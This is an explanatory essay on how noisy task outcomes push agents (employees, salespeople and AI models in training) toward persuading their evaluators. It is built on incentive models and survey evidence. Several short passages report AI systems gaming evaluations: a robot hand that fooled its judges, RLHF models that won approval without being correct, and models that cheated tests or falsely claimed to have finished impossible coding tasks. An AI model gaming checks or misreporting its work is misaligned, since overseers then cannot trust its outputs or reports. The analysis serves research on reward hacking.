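# How outcome noise in unpredictable tasks pushes agents toward persuading their evaluators

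## Agents, evaluators and where the noise enters

Employees, grant applicants and AI models in training all depend on someone else's judgement of their work. They can get a better evaluation by doing the task better or by persuading the evaluator. Which is more effective depends partly on how closely good results follow good work. When chance decides much of the result, extra work is hard to detect in it, and an hour spent persuading the evaluator may improve the evaluation more than an hour spent on the task.

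Economists came to this subject by studying office politics. Milgrom (1988) argued in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that employees will waste time trying to sway managers who have discretion over decisions that affect them. An efficient organisation therefore limits that discretion, especially where a decision matters a lot to employees and little to the firm.

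Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar worry. Developers often train a model by having people or a second model score its answers, then adjusting it towards whatever scored well, which can include answers that only look good. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 case in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely raised correctness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes models whose output improves in appearance faster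 than in quality, especially on work that is hard to check. Its evidence comes mostly from one researcher's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Luck plays no obvious part in any of these cases. The robot hand's trick worked because its judges had a blind spot, and grasping an object depends little on chance. The more specific idea about noise is that when an agent can sway its judge, adding chance to the outcomes strengthens its incentive to do so.

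### From work to reward

An analyst who picks shares for an investment fund is an agent, and picking shares is the task. The outcome is whether the shares rise or fall. At the end of the year the head of the fund, who is the evaluator, forms a view of the analyst. That view determines the analyst's bonus, which is the reward. The evaluator can also be a group, such as a grant panel, or a model. AI developers call a language model that grades another model's output an LLM judge, and they often use its grades as the other model's training reward.

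Chance can enter this chain in two places. Outcome noise is chance variation in how the task turns out, given what the agent does. For example, the analyst recommends a sound company and its main factory burns down. Evaluation noise is chance variation in how the evaluator judges the same work or outcome. For example, the head of the fund gives the same record different marks on different days.

Occupations differ enormously in how predictable their outcomes are. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein argued that whether an expert's intuition deserves trust depends largely on how predictable the environment is. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. Share prices are much harder to predict,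 because any public information that predicted a price would already be reflected in it. Long-range political events are also hard to predict, and highly educated specialists forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Predictability in this sense is close to low outcome noise but not identical to it. A nurse may foresee a death that no care could prevent, in which case the outcome is predictable but does not depend on the nurse's work.

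Skill can matter even when outcomes are noisy. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the games where people can learn real skill, although a good player still loses plenty of hands. Noise reduces how much an evaluator can learn from a result. Reliability is the share of the variation in outcomes, from 0 to 1, that reflects the agent's quality rather than chance. It is low for a single hand of poker and much higher for the total over thousands of hands, so the amount of noise an agent faces depends on how many results the evaluator pools before deciding.

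The same article describes a 1970 demonstration of evaluation noise. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, estimating how much weight they gave each of the test's 11 scales, and tested both the models and the clinicians on new cases. A clinician's model was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time.

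Some employers remove the evaluator's judgement by using outcome pay, such as a sales commission, in which a fixed rule ties the reward to measured results. The agent is then fully exposed to outcome noise but has much less reason to charm anyone. For many jobs, no such rule is practical. Objective measures of performance are hard to find, as de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, so employers rely on supervisors' opinions instead.

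### Persuasion, explanation and manipulation

Researchers often use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses this broad sense, then distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the other person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses that person's capacity to reason. For a question about how an agent spends its effort, it is more useful to define persuasion narrowly, as effort spent making the evaluator's judgement more favourable without improving the work.

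Honest explanation can look much like persuasion from outside. An analyst who honestly tells the head of the fund about the factory fire is still hoping for a better mark. But an agent who explains honestly is trying to help the evaluator judge accurately, rather than just to get a high mark, and so includes inconvenient facts that may well lower the mark, such as the analyst having read a report on the factory's poor fire safety. Evaluators most need an agent's account when outcomes are noisy, because a bad result then reveals little about the quality of the work, and the agent usually knows the work best. Noise therefore makes honest explanation more valuable, but it also gives agents more room to persuade.

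Manipulation is persuasion that makes the evaluator's decision worse. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) lists the usual means as distorting information, withholding it, or structuring it to undermine an informed decision. An analyst who shows the head of the fund only the winning picks is manipulating. If the analyst instead spends a week on handsome slides about the full record, the fund loses a week of analysis, but this is persuasion without manipulation because nobody is misled. Philosophers still dispute where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that even a selection of true facts may manipulate. It also discusses surgeons who quote a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, two descriptions of the same risk that seem to lead patients to different choices.

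Economists draw the boundary elsewhere, using the term "influence activities" for anything employees do to win a better assessment, including some useful work. In 1988, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts divided these activities into productive ones, such as putting extra effort into tasks the evaluator happens to see, and non-productive ones, such as doing the evaluator personal favours. De Janvry and colleagues, who studied junior civil servants in rural China, give working harder on the evaluating supervisor's assignments as an example of the productive kind, and making the supervisor's tea or collecting the supervisor's children from school as examples of the non-productive kind.

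Their model puts the split into two lines. Each civil servant has two supervisors. Let $X$ be effort on work that both of them value, $x_j$ effort on tasks that only supervisor $j$ assigns or sees, and $u_j$ effort spent flattering supervisor $j$. What the organisation gets is

$$P = X + x_1 + x_2,$$

and the score that supervisor $j$ gives is

$$Y_j = \alpha X + x_j + u_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight a supervisor puts on the common work. Flattery raises the score and adds nothing to performance. Because the three kinds of effort share one fixed budget of time, it also takes hours away from the rest. Persuasion in the narrow sense corresponds to $u_j$. The effort $x_j$ falls outside it, since it does improve some of the work, though perhaps not the work the organisation needs most. Neither equation has a term for luck. The model therefore explains why people flatter a known evaluator,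 and leaves open whether they would flatter more in a noisier job.

*Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) explains why evaluators often cannot ignore attempts to influence them. Decision makers rely on other people for information, often the same people the decision will affect. The US Congress, for example, has to ask the military what the military needs. Evaluators also tend not to keep promises to disregard influence. A firm might want to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one, but when the post falls vacant, it will want the candidate with the best credentials. The workers foresee this and work on their credentials at the expense of their current jobs.

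### Three tasks

A small example shows how noise can make persuasion the better choice for an agent. The agent can put all its effort into either the task or persuading the evaluator. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but if the task fails, an agent that chose persuasion still has a 30% chance of convincing the evaluator and getting 1. That agent also gets 1 whenever the task succeeds without its effort.

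In a predictable task, work raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%, so an agent that works earns 0.90 on average. An agent that tries persuasion instead still succeeds 20% of the time, and it persuades the evaluator after 30% of its failures, so it earns 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.44. The other two rows below use the same calculation. The last column shows how often persuasion would have to succeed after a failure for the two choices to earn the same on average.

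| Task | Success without work | Success with work | Working earns | Persuading earns | Break-even persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 20% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.44 | 87.5% |
| Noisy | 45% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.615 | 18% |
| Difficult | 2% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.314 | 8% |

The noisy task is only slightly harder than the predictable one. Averaged over working and not working, the chance of success is 50% in the noisy task and 55% in the predictable one. Compared with doing nothing, persuasion adds less reward in the noisy task (0.165) than in the predictable one (0.24), because there are fewer failures to explain away. But the gain from work falls much further, from 0.70 to 0.10. The relative return to persuasion is the reward from one more unit of persuasion divided by the reward from one more unit of real work. If one unit is the agent's whole effort, this ratio rises from about 0.34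 to 1.65.

This can happen even when work is no less effective. Suppose success means clearing a fixed quality threshold, work adds the same amount to quality in both tasks, and quality also varies randomly along a bell curve. If the random variation becomes about eight times larger, the chances of success change from 20% without work and 90% with it to roughly 46% and 56%. A fuller model can treat noise as a separate variable in this way.

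The fixed 30% success rate for persuasion is the most artificial number here. Bad luck is a more believable excuse in noisy tasks, so persuasion may well succeed more often in them. But an evaluator who has heard the excuse many times may be harder to persuade.

Evaluation noise behaves differently, and its effect depends on where it enters. In the predictable task, suppose the evaluator misreads four results in ten, taking successes for failures and failures for successes, before the agent has said anything. Working now earns 0.58 and persuading earns 0.61, so the agent does better by persuading. Suppose instead that the evaluator reads the results correctly and hears the agent out, but a committee then reverses four verdicts in ten at random. Working still earns 0.58, but persuading earns only 0.49. Errors in reading the result make it weaker evidence of work, much as outcome noise does,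 while random reversals at the end reduce the value of both work and persuasion.

Persuasion has its largest advantage in the difficult task, but noise is not the main reason. A task is difficult if success is unlikely even with full effort. Always predicting failure in the difficult task would be right at least 90% of the time, while no prediction in the noisy task is much more accurate than a coin toss. Success is also better evidence of work in the difficult task, where an agent who worked is five times as likely to succeed as one who did not. In the noisy task, an agent who worked is only about 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

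When a task is impossible, the outcome is certain, so work earns exactly 0 while persuasion earns 0.30. AI developers run tests of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Cheating the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. These rates are evidence about the effect of difficulty, not of noise.

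Difficulty and noise are easy to confuse in experiments because both make agents more likely to choose persuasion. Zaman and colleagues, for instance, varied difficulty by having a model play a seller whose product was good, mixed or defective. With the defective product, the seller could not make the sale by answering honestly. A test of noise would have to hold the average odds of success constant and vary only how much the outcome depends on the work.

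## How outcome noise changes the return to work and to persuasion

In the three-task example, persuasion had a fixed chance of success. A more realistic evaluator knows that luck affects outcomes and that agents talk up their work, and decides how much to trust the outcome and the agent's account of it. With such an evaluator, outcome noise can still push an agent towards persuasion, but only if it weakens the link between work and reward more than the link between persuasion and reward. Under some common pay arrangements, noise weakens both links equally or does not weaken either.

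### When noise leaves the balance unchanged

Suppose an investment analyst earns a fixed share of measured profit and is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay and not how much it varies. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so an extra hour of work adds as much to expected pay in a volatile market as in a calm one. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) derives this result for piece rates, which pay a fixed sum per unit of output. Workers invest in skill until the cost of a little more skill equals the piece rate, so the amount of luck doesn't affect how much they invest.

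Under a fixed rule, the closest thing to persuasion is inflating the measured result. Göx and Michaeli (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion, Incentive Contracting, and Performance Manipulation*, studied a manager who divides effort between real work, $a_r$, and "window dressing", $a_t$, which raises reported earnings without raising the firm's value. Reported earnings are

$$y = r a_r + t a_t + \varepsilon,$$

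where $r$ and $t$ are the amounts that a unit of each activity adds and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The manager receives a fixed sum plus a share $v$ of reported earnings. If each activity costs the manager $c a^2/2$, the best choices are $a_r = vr/c$ and $a_t = vt/c$. Their ratio is $t/r$, which depends on neither the noise nor the pay rate. An employer whose managers dislike risk might cut $v$ when earnings become noisier, but the cut would reduce work and window dressing in the same proportion. If the manager has no way to inflate the result, $t$ is zero and window dressing earns nothing at any level of noise.

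Contests are different because noise does reduce the incentive to work. In Lazear and Rosen's basic contest, two equally able workers compete for a prize $W_1$, and the loser gets $W_2$. Each worker's output is skill plus luck. A little more skill changes a worker's pay only if it turns a narrow loss into a win, so the return to skill is

$$(W_1 - W_2)\,f(0),$$

where $f(0)$ is the probability density of a tie, a measure of how often luck leaves the two almost level. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $f(0) = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, and doubling $\sigma$ halves the return to skill.

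Lazear and Rosen did not include persuasion, but it can be added to their model. If a unit of work raises the score by 1 and a unit of persuasion raises it by $g$, the return to persuasion is $g$ times the return to work. Doubling $\sigma$ halves both returns, so their ratio stays at $g$. An employer could restore the incentive to work by doubling the gap between the prizes, but this would also restore the incentive to persuade.

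Lazear and Rosen point out that a fixed pass mark creates the same incentives as competing against a rival, so more noise can either raise or lower the returns to work and persuasion. Suppose an agent expects to miss the mark by 10 points. If luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, one more point from either work or persuasion barely changes the chance of passing, because the agent will almost certainly fail anyway. With a standard deviation of 10, one more point raises that chance by about 2.5 percentage points, and with 40, by about 1.

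In all these arrangements, work and persuasion affect the same noisy number. In the earlier example, though, the agent made its case to the evaluator after the result was known, so luck in the result could not obscure the effect of persuasion. Many agents can also persuade their evaluators directly, through meetings, written reports or a friendly relationship.

### An evaluator with two sources of information

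The head of the fund can judge the analyst by the results of the analyst's picks and by the impression the analyst makes in person and on paper. A rational evaluator relies more on whichever is more informative. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) gives the usual rule for beliefs and signals that follow bell curves: the updated estimate is an average of the earlier belief and the new signal, weighted by their precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal with twice the variance gets half as much weight relative to the others.

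The simplest case has only one signal. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) work through a two-period version of a model from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). An agent chooses how hard to work, at a cost of half the square of the effort. The outcome is the agent's quality plus effort plus noise. A manager sees only the outcome and uses it to estimate the agent's quality, which determines the agent's later pay. If quality has variance $V_q$ and the noise has variance $V_o$, the agent's effort is

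$$e^* = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_o}.$$

This fraction is the reliability of the outcome. If it is a fifth, one more unit of output raises the manager's estimate by a fifth of a unit, and the agent works a fifth as hard as it would if luck did not affect outcomes.

Now give the evaluator a second signal. Let $q$ be the agent's quality, $e$ its work and $p$ its persuasion:

$$\text{outcome} = q + e + \text{noise of variance } V_o,$$

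$$\text{impression} = q + g\,p + \text{noise of variance } V_i.$$

The number $g$ measures how much a unit of persuasion improves the impression. The evaluator subtracts the work and persuasion it expects, then combines what is left with its earlier belief about the agent. The weights on the outcome and the impression are

$$w_o = \frac{1/V_o}{1/V_q + 1/V_o + 1/V_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/V_i}{1/V_q + 1/V_o + 1/V_i}.$$

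If the reward equals the evaluator's estimate of quality, one more unit of work earns $w_o$ and one more unit of persuasion earns $g\,w_i$. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative return to persuasion:

$$\frac{g\,w_i}{w_o} = g\,\frac{V_o}{V_i}.$$

Doubling the variance of the outcome noise therefore doubles the relative return to persuasion. If work costs $e^2/2$ and persuasion costs $p^2/2$, the agent does $w_o$ units of work and $g\,w_i$ units of persuasion. The table shows the results when $V_q$, $V_i$ and $g$ all equal 1.

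| Outcome noise ($V_o$) | Weight on outcome | Weight on impression | Relative return to persuasion | Persuasion's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4 | 80% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the relative return to persuasion rises sixteenfold, mostly because the return to work falls to a sixth of its starting value. The absolute return to persuasion rises by a factor of about 2.7, and the agent's total effort falls from 0.83 to 0.56. The absolute return to persuasion has a limit. Even if outcomes were pure luck, the evaluator would still give some weight to its earlier belief, so the weight on the impression could not exceed $V_q/(V_q+V_i)$, or 0.5 here.

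Averaging outcomes reverses the effect. If each outcome has a noise variance of 4, the average of 16 outcomes with independent noise has a noise variance of 0.25, which moves the agent from the bottom row to the top. This assumes the evaluator's impression does not become more precise over the same period.

Accounting researchers have reached a similar conclusion about company reports. According to *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), when investors know more about a firm's performance from other sources, they rely less on the manager's report, so the manager has less reason to bias it.

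### Why agents persuade evaluators who expect it

The agent in this model tries to persuade the evaluator even though the evaluator anticipates persuasion and subtracts it. Economists call this signal jamming, and Holmstrom explained it with a manager whose future wages depend on how talented the labour market believes the manager to be. Hard work raises output and makes the manager look more talented. Employers can work out how hard a manager in that position will work and adjust for it, so the manager "cannot fool the market", in Holmstrom's words. But working less than employers expect would make the manager's talent look lower than it is.

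The manager in Holmstrom's model jams the signal by working, which at least produces something. An agent can jam the evaluator's impression in the same way by persuading. In the bottom row of the table, the evaluator expects 0.44 units of persuasion and subtracts them from the impression. An agent that stopped persuading would save effort worth 0.10 in reward, but its impression would be 0.44 lower than the evaluator expected. Because the evaluator gives the impression a weight of 0.44, the agent's reward would fall by 0.20, so it keeps persuading. The evaluator's estimates are right on average, so agents as a group gain nothing, yet each still spends the effort. Teaching evaluators to expect persuasion does not remove the incentive if they keep giving impressions the same weight.

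Holmstrom also found that when a manager's talent is fixed, the incentive to work fades as employers learn about it, because early results change their opinion a great deal and later ones hardly change it. This would lead young people to work harder, and Holmstrom cites some evidence from 1981, though not overwhelming, that they are more productive. In the model with two signals, a long record shrinks $V_q$, which reduces the return to persuasion as well as the return to work. The ratio between the two returns does not depend on $V_q$, so an agent with a long record puts in less effort overall but divides it between work and persuasion in the same way.

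The effect of noise also depends on how much the manager values future wages. If talent drifts over time, employers never finish learning, and the manager always has some reason to work. Holmstrom showed that noisier output then weakens the incentive, except for a manager who values future wages as much as present ones. That manager works at the efficient level whatever the noise. With noisier output, employers revise their opinion less after each result but take longer to replace it with newer evidence, so the total effect of each result is the same but spread over a longer time. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

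This exception disappears once the evaluator also uses an impression. For a perfectly patient agent, the long-run returns to a one-unit improvement in the outcome and a one-unit improvement in the impression still add up to 1, but they are split in proportion to the precision of the two signals. With $V_i$ and $g$ equal to 1, the return to work is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 when $V_o$ is 0.25, 1 and 4, and the return to persuasion is the remainder. The relative return to persuasion is again $g\,V_o/V_i$.

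### Noisy impressions

Noise in the evaluator's impressions, unlike outcome noise, reduces the share of effort that goes to persuasion. If the outcome variance is 1 and the impression variance rises from 1 to 4, persuasion's share falls from 50% to 20%. If both variances are 4, the share returns to 50%. Misread results, as in the earlier example, add to the outcome variance $V_o$ instead.

In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, Si and Zhou (2026) found that noisy evaluation can help the evaluator by discouraging persuasion. In their model, an applicant can put effort into improving a test score or a similar signal. The effort produces nothing useful, but better applicants can improve the signal more easily. The evaluator sees the signal with some noise and approves or rejects the applicant. When the signal is already very precise, applicants who make the effort almost always pass and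 those who don't almost always fail. More precision then corrects few errors, but it makes success more certain for anyone who tries, so more unqualified applicants try and the evaluator ends up worse off. This doesn't happen if the evaluator can commit in advance to a high enough approval standard.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) reports a similar effect when an evaluator watches an agent over time. For some parameter values, a less noisy performance measure slows the evaluator's learning because the agent manipulates the measure more. But with almost no noise, the evaluator learns the agent's type almost at once.

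In that model the agent manipulates the performance measure itself. An analyst who overstates the value of the fund's holdings does the same, and noisy profits make both the overstatement and real work less effective. The argument that noise encourages persuasion therefore applies to agents who can influence the evaluator by means other than the results, but not to agents who can only falsify the results.

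The agent responds to the weights the evaluator actually uses, even if they are wrong. Suppose impressions have a variance of 4, but a confident evaluator treats it as 1. With outcome noise of 1, the relative return to persuasion is then 1, compared with 0.25 under a well-calibrated evaluator. An evaluator who mistakes luck for skill has the opposite bias and gives too much weight to outcomes. This protects the incentive to work but also rewards lucky agents.

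### Work that also makes a good impression

So far, work has improved only the outcome. Often it improves the impression too, since an analyst who has studied a company closely will usually write a better memo about it. If each unit of work improves the impression by $d$, the return to work becomes $w_o + d\,w_i$, and the relative return to persuasion is

$$\frac{g\,w_i}{w_o + d\,w_i} = \frac{g\,V_o}{V_i + d\,V_o}.$$

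The relative return to persuasion cannot exceed $g/d$, however noisy outcomes become. If $d$ is 0.5 and the other values are as in the table, the relative return at the three levels of noise is 0.22, 0.67 and 1.33, instead of 0.25, 1 and 4. It approaches 2 as outcomes become pure luck. If a unit of work impresses the evaluator as much as a unit of persuasion does, persuasion never has a higher return than work.

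The size of $d$ depends largely on what the evaluator looks at. It will be high if a head of fund reads the full analysis and checks its reasoning, and low if they hear only a five-minute summary. In de Janvry and colleagues' model of civil servants, $d$ equals $g$ for tasks that the supervisor sees, so the supervisor's score gives civil servants no reason to prefer flattery to those tasks.

An agent may also care about the work for its own sake, which likewise limits the effect of noise. Wang and Huang (2026) model something similar in AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. A fraction $\lambda$ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the designer's real objective. From a few general assumptions, they prove that the agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation leaves out. Their model has no outcome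 noise, so this kind of distortion can occur without noise.

Putting $\lambda$ into the two-signal model changes the relative return to persuasion to

$$\frac{\lambda g\,w_i}{\lambda w_o + (1-\lambda)}.$$

In the noisiest row of the table, an agent motivated only by the evaluation has a relative return of 4. If a tenth of its motivation comes from the real value of the work, the figure falls to 2, and if half does, it falls to 0.4. Modest intrinsic motivation matters most in noisy tasks, where the evaluation gives little reason to work.

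### Agents who differ in persuasiveness

An evaluator who knows how much persuasion to expect can subtract it exactly. This becomes impossible when agents differ widely in how persuasive they are or how keen they are to persuade. The evaluator can still subtract the average, but will then misjudge agents whose persuasion is far from it, overrating those who persuade more.

Fischer and Verrecchia modelled this problem in 2000, for a manager who reports a firm's earnings to investors. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model. The manager sees the earnings, which are a noisy guide to the firm's value, and can add a bias to the report at some personal cost. Investors do not know how much the manager gains from a higher share price. In equilibrium, the weight that they put on the report is

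$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2 + (\beta/c)^2\sigma_x^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the firm's value, $\sigma_n^2$ the noise in the earnings, $c$ the cost of bias and $\sigma_x^2$ the investors' uncertainty about the manager's motive. The last term in the denominator acts like extra noise. If everything else equals 1, investors who know the motive give the report a weight of 0.50. With $\sigma_x^2$ at 1 the weight falls to 0.45, and with $\sigma_x^2$ at 4 it falls to 0.39. The manager's average bias falls in proportion, because a report that investors trust less is less worth distorting.

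The same reasoning applies to impressions. In the two-signal model, an agent with persuasiveness $g$ does $g\,w_i$ units of persuasion, which improves its impression by $g^2 w_i$. Suppose that $g^2$ averages 1 across agents, has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to their quality. The evaluator then has to treat impressions as noisier, with a variance of $V_i + 4w_i^2$. If the evaluator chooses the best fixed weights, an agent with $g = 1$ has a relative return to persuasion of 0.23, 0.77 and 2.7 at the three levels of outcome noise. Giving impressions less weight offsets part of the effect of outcome noise, and the offset is largest in the noisiest task, where agents persuade most. Even in that task, the return to persuasion is nearly three times the return to work.

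An evaluator can judge agents more accurately by giving a signal they can manipulate less weight than the evidence seems to justify. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) compared three evaluators who each see one such signal, such as a test score or a website's text. In their numerical example, a naive evaluator who ignores manipulation gives the signal a weight of 1. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the data that agents produce in response settles on 0.68. The most accurate policy is to commit to 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the evaluator uses the information in the signal, but it reduces manipulation and so makes the signal more informative.

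The commitment is hard to keep. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data justify a weight of 0.74, so the evaluator will be tempted to rely on the signal more. In a competitive market, an evaluator that resists may lose out to rivals that use the higher weight. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores, for example, would be at a disadvantage.

Higher stakes make the underlying problem worse. Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed in a companion paper, *Muddled Information*, that when agents gain more from a good signal, the signal reveals more about their skill at gaming it and less about the quality the evaluator wanted to measure. This is no loss for some jobs, such as sales, where a firm may want to know how persuasive a candidate is. Frankel and Kartik note that their case for a lower weight can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability.

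### Noise and expectations that respond to the agent

The model treats outcome noise as fixed, but agents can often choose how much risk to take. In *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022), an agent knows whether it is good or bad and chooses how noisy its results will be. The evaluator sees the result but not the choice, then decides whether to keep the agent. Bad agents choose more noise because an average result would expose them. When the unavoidable noise is small, the evaluator keeps only agents whose results fall in a middle range, since an extremely good result probably came from a gamble. Espinosa and Ray also describe Hvide's 2002 finding that contestants take a lot of risk and do little work if they can freely add noise and the highest output wins. The neutral result for contests therefore concerns only how agents divide their effort when they can't control the noise.

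A persuasive agent has another reason to choose risky assignments. If the head of the fund knows an assignment is risky, they will give less weight to the results and more to their impression of the analyst. This helps analysts who are more charming than average.

The model also assumes that work adds the same amount to the outcome for every agent, so outcomes are equally informative about quality however hard the agent works. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) examines the case where effort changes how much a result reveals about ability, which can make the evaluator's expectations self-fulfilling.

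Suppose every agent succeeds 20% of the time without working, while with work able agents succeed 90% of the time and less able ones 40%. An evaluator who expects no work will attribute any success to luck and give no credit for it, so the agent has no reason to work and can raise its reward only through persuasion. If the evaluator instead expects work, they will treat success at the same task as a sign of ability, which gives the agent a reason to work.

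## Pay and performance ratings in sales when revenue is noisy

Employers can count the revenue each salesperson brings in, so they can choose between paying a commission, which is a form of outcome pay, and paying a salary while letting a manager's opinion decide raises and promotions. Salespeople only partly control their revenue, because it also depends on competitors' marketing, the firm's own advertising and the state of the industry. If employers respond to this noise by relying less on commission and more on a manager's judgement, they give salespeople a new reason to try to influence that judgement.

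### Why noise lowers the best commission

Under a fixed pay rule, luck has no effect on how hard a risk-neutral agent works. But most salespeople dislike having their income depend on luck, so a firm that pays commission has to compensate them for the risk, and this costs more as revenue becomes noisier.

Suppose a salesperson puts in effort $e$ and brings in revenue of $e$ plus noise with variance $V$. The firm pays a salary $s$ and a share $b$ of the revenue. Effort costs the salesperson $ce^2/2$. The risk in the pay is as unwelcome as a pay cut of $rb^2V/2$, where $r$ measures risk aversion. The job is therefore worth

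$$s + be - \frac{ce^2}{2} - \frac{rb^2V}{2}$$

to the salesperson, whose best choice of effort is $e = b/c$. The salary only moves money between the two sides, so the firm does best by choosing the commission that makes the job worth most to both of them together. Their combined gain is

$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{rb^2V}{2},$$

which is largest when

$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + rcV}.$$

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives this as the standard formula in the economics of incentives, but argues that it often predicts badly. If the salesperson doesn't mind risk, $r$ is zero and the best commission is 100% at any level of noise. The firm then takes its profit by setting a low or even negative salary.

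Persuasion is worthwhile to a salesperson only if a manager's opinion affects the reward, for example through promotions or the allocation of good territories. A lower commission is not enough by itself, because on a salary that nobody could change, neither selling nor flattery would raise pay. Suppose a unit of persuasion earns 0.2 through the manager's opinion, however noisy revenue is, while a unit of work earns only the commission. The table shows the results when $r$ and $c$ both equal 1. Its last column gives the cost of the risk if the firm keeps the commission at 0.8 regardless of noise.

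| Outcome noise ($V$) | Best commission | Relative return to persuasion | Cost of risk at a commission of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.28 |

The relative return to persuasion quadruples from the top row to the bottom row because the firm has cut the commission. This adds to the precision-weighting effect, in which a manager gives noisy results less weight when judging a salesperson.

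An employer who foresees the persuasion might choose a different contract. *Are you a good employee or simply a good guy?* (Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara, 2013) models an employer who sees an employee's output and a supervision signal of the employee's effort. The employee can manipulate the signal, but doing so takes time away from productive work. The possibility of manipulation generally weakens incentives and makes it more expensive to get the efficient amount of work. If manipulation reduces output enough, however, the employer may prefer strong incentives that deter it altogether.

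In the 2012 version of *Are you a Good Employee or Simply a Good Guy?*, the employer tolerates influence activities by low-productivity workers but not by high-productivity ones, whose pay depends more on hard evidence. To see why, suppose two salespeople each spend five hours a week cultivating their manager, and a contract to prevent this would cost the firm an extra $500 per person. If one normally makes the firm $40 an hour, the lost time costs $200 and the firm should tolerate it. If the other makes $200 an hour, the lost time costs $1,000 and the contract is worth buying.

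Both versions also find that the employer may do better without supervision, even if it is free or nearly free. Supervision provides information about effort, but it also creates a signal that employees can spend their time manipulating.

Together with the commission formula, this suggests that employers should tolerate more persuasion where revenue is noisy. Deterring it requires tying pay strongly to outcomes, which is expensive when outcomes depend on luck. In the noisiest row of the table, a commission of 0.8 carries a risk cost of 1.28, more than the 0.8 of revenue the salesperson would bring in on average.

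### Do noisier sales jobs pay less commission?

Basu, Lal and colleagues (1985) built a model of this kind for sales in *Salesforce Compensation Plans*. It predicts that firms with more uncertain sales will pay a larger part of their salespeople's income as salary. Researchers have tested this in several surveys, with conflicting results.

Ghosh and John (2001), in *Experimental Evidence for Agency Models of Salesforce Compensation*, review the main studies testing the prediction that greater uncertainty goes with more salary. John and Weitz (1989) studied 161 salesforces and found no support for it, although other researchers have described their results as conditional support. Coughlan and Narasimhan (1992) used data on 286 companies and found, if anything, a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Lal, Outland and Staelin (1994) studied 157 individual salespeople from four salesforces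 and found that greater uncertainty did go with more salary.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the surveys measured. John and Weitz used the difficulty of forecasting sales, but sales can be hard to forecast because a firm doesn't know how much effort its salespeople will make, which isn't outcome noise. Coughlan and Narasimhan used the number of calls needed to close a sale, which is closer to task difficulty than to noise. Lal and colleagues asked how hard it was to forecast a particular salesperson's results given that person's effort, which is nearly the definition of outcome noise. Theirs is the only one of the three surveys to support the prediction, but it covers only four salesforces, a narrow range of employers.

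Joseph and Kalwani (1995), in *The Impact of Environmental Uncertainty on the Design of Salesforce Compensation Plans*, suspected that earlier studies had failed because they ignored salespeople's attitudes to risk. They sent a questionnaire to 836 American firms, and 125 gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. They measured uncertainty by how much a typical salesperson's sales fluctuated from year to year. They then divided the firms at the median on uncertainty and on risk aversion, and compared the share of pay from commission and bonuses.

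| Salespeople's attitude to risk | Incentive share, stable sales | Incentive share, volatile sales |
|---|---|---|
| More tolerant of risk | 49% | 53% |
| More averse to risk | 33% | 17% |
| All firms | 39% | 39% |

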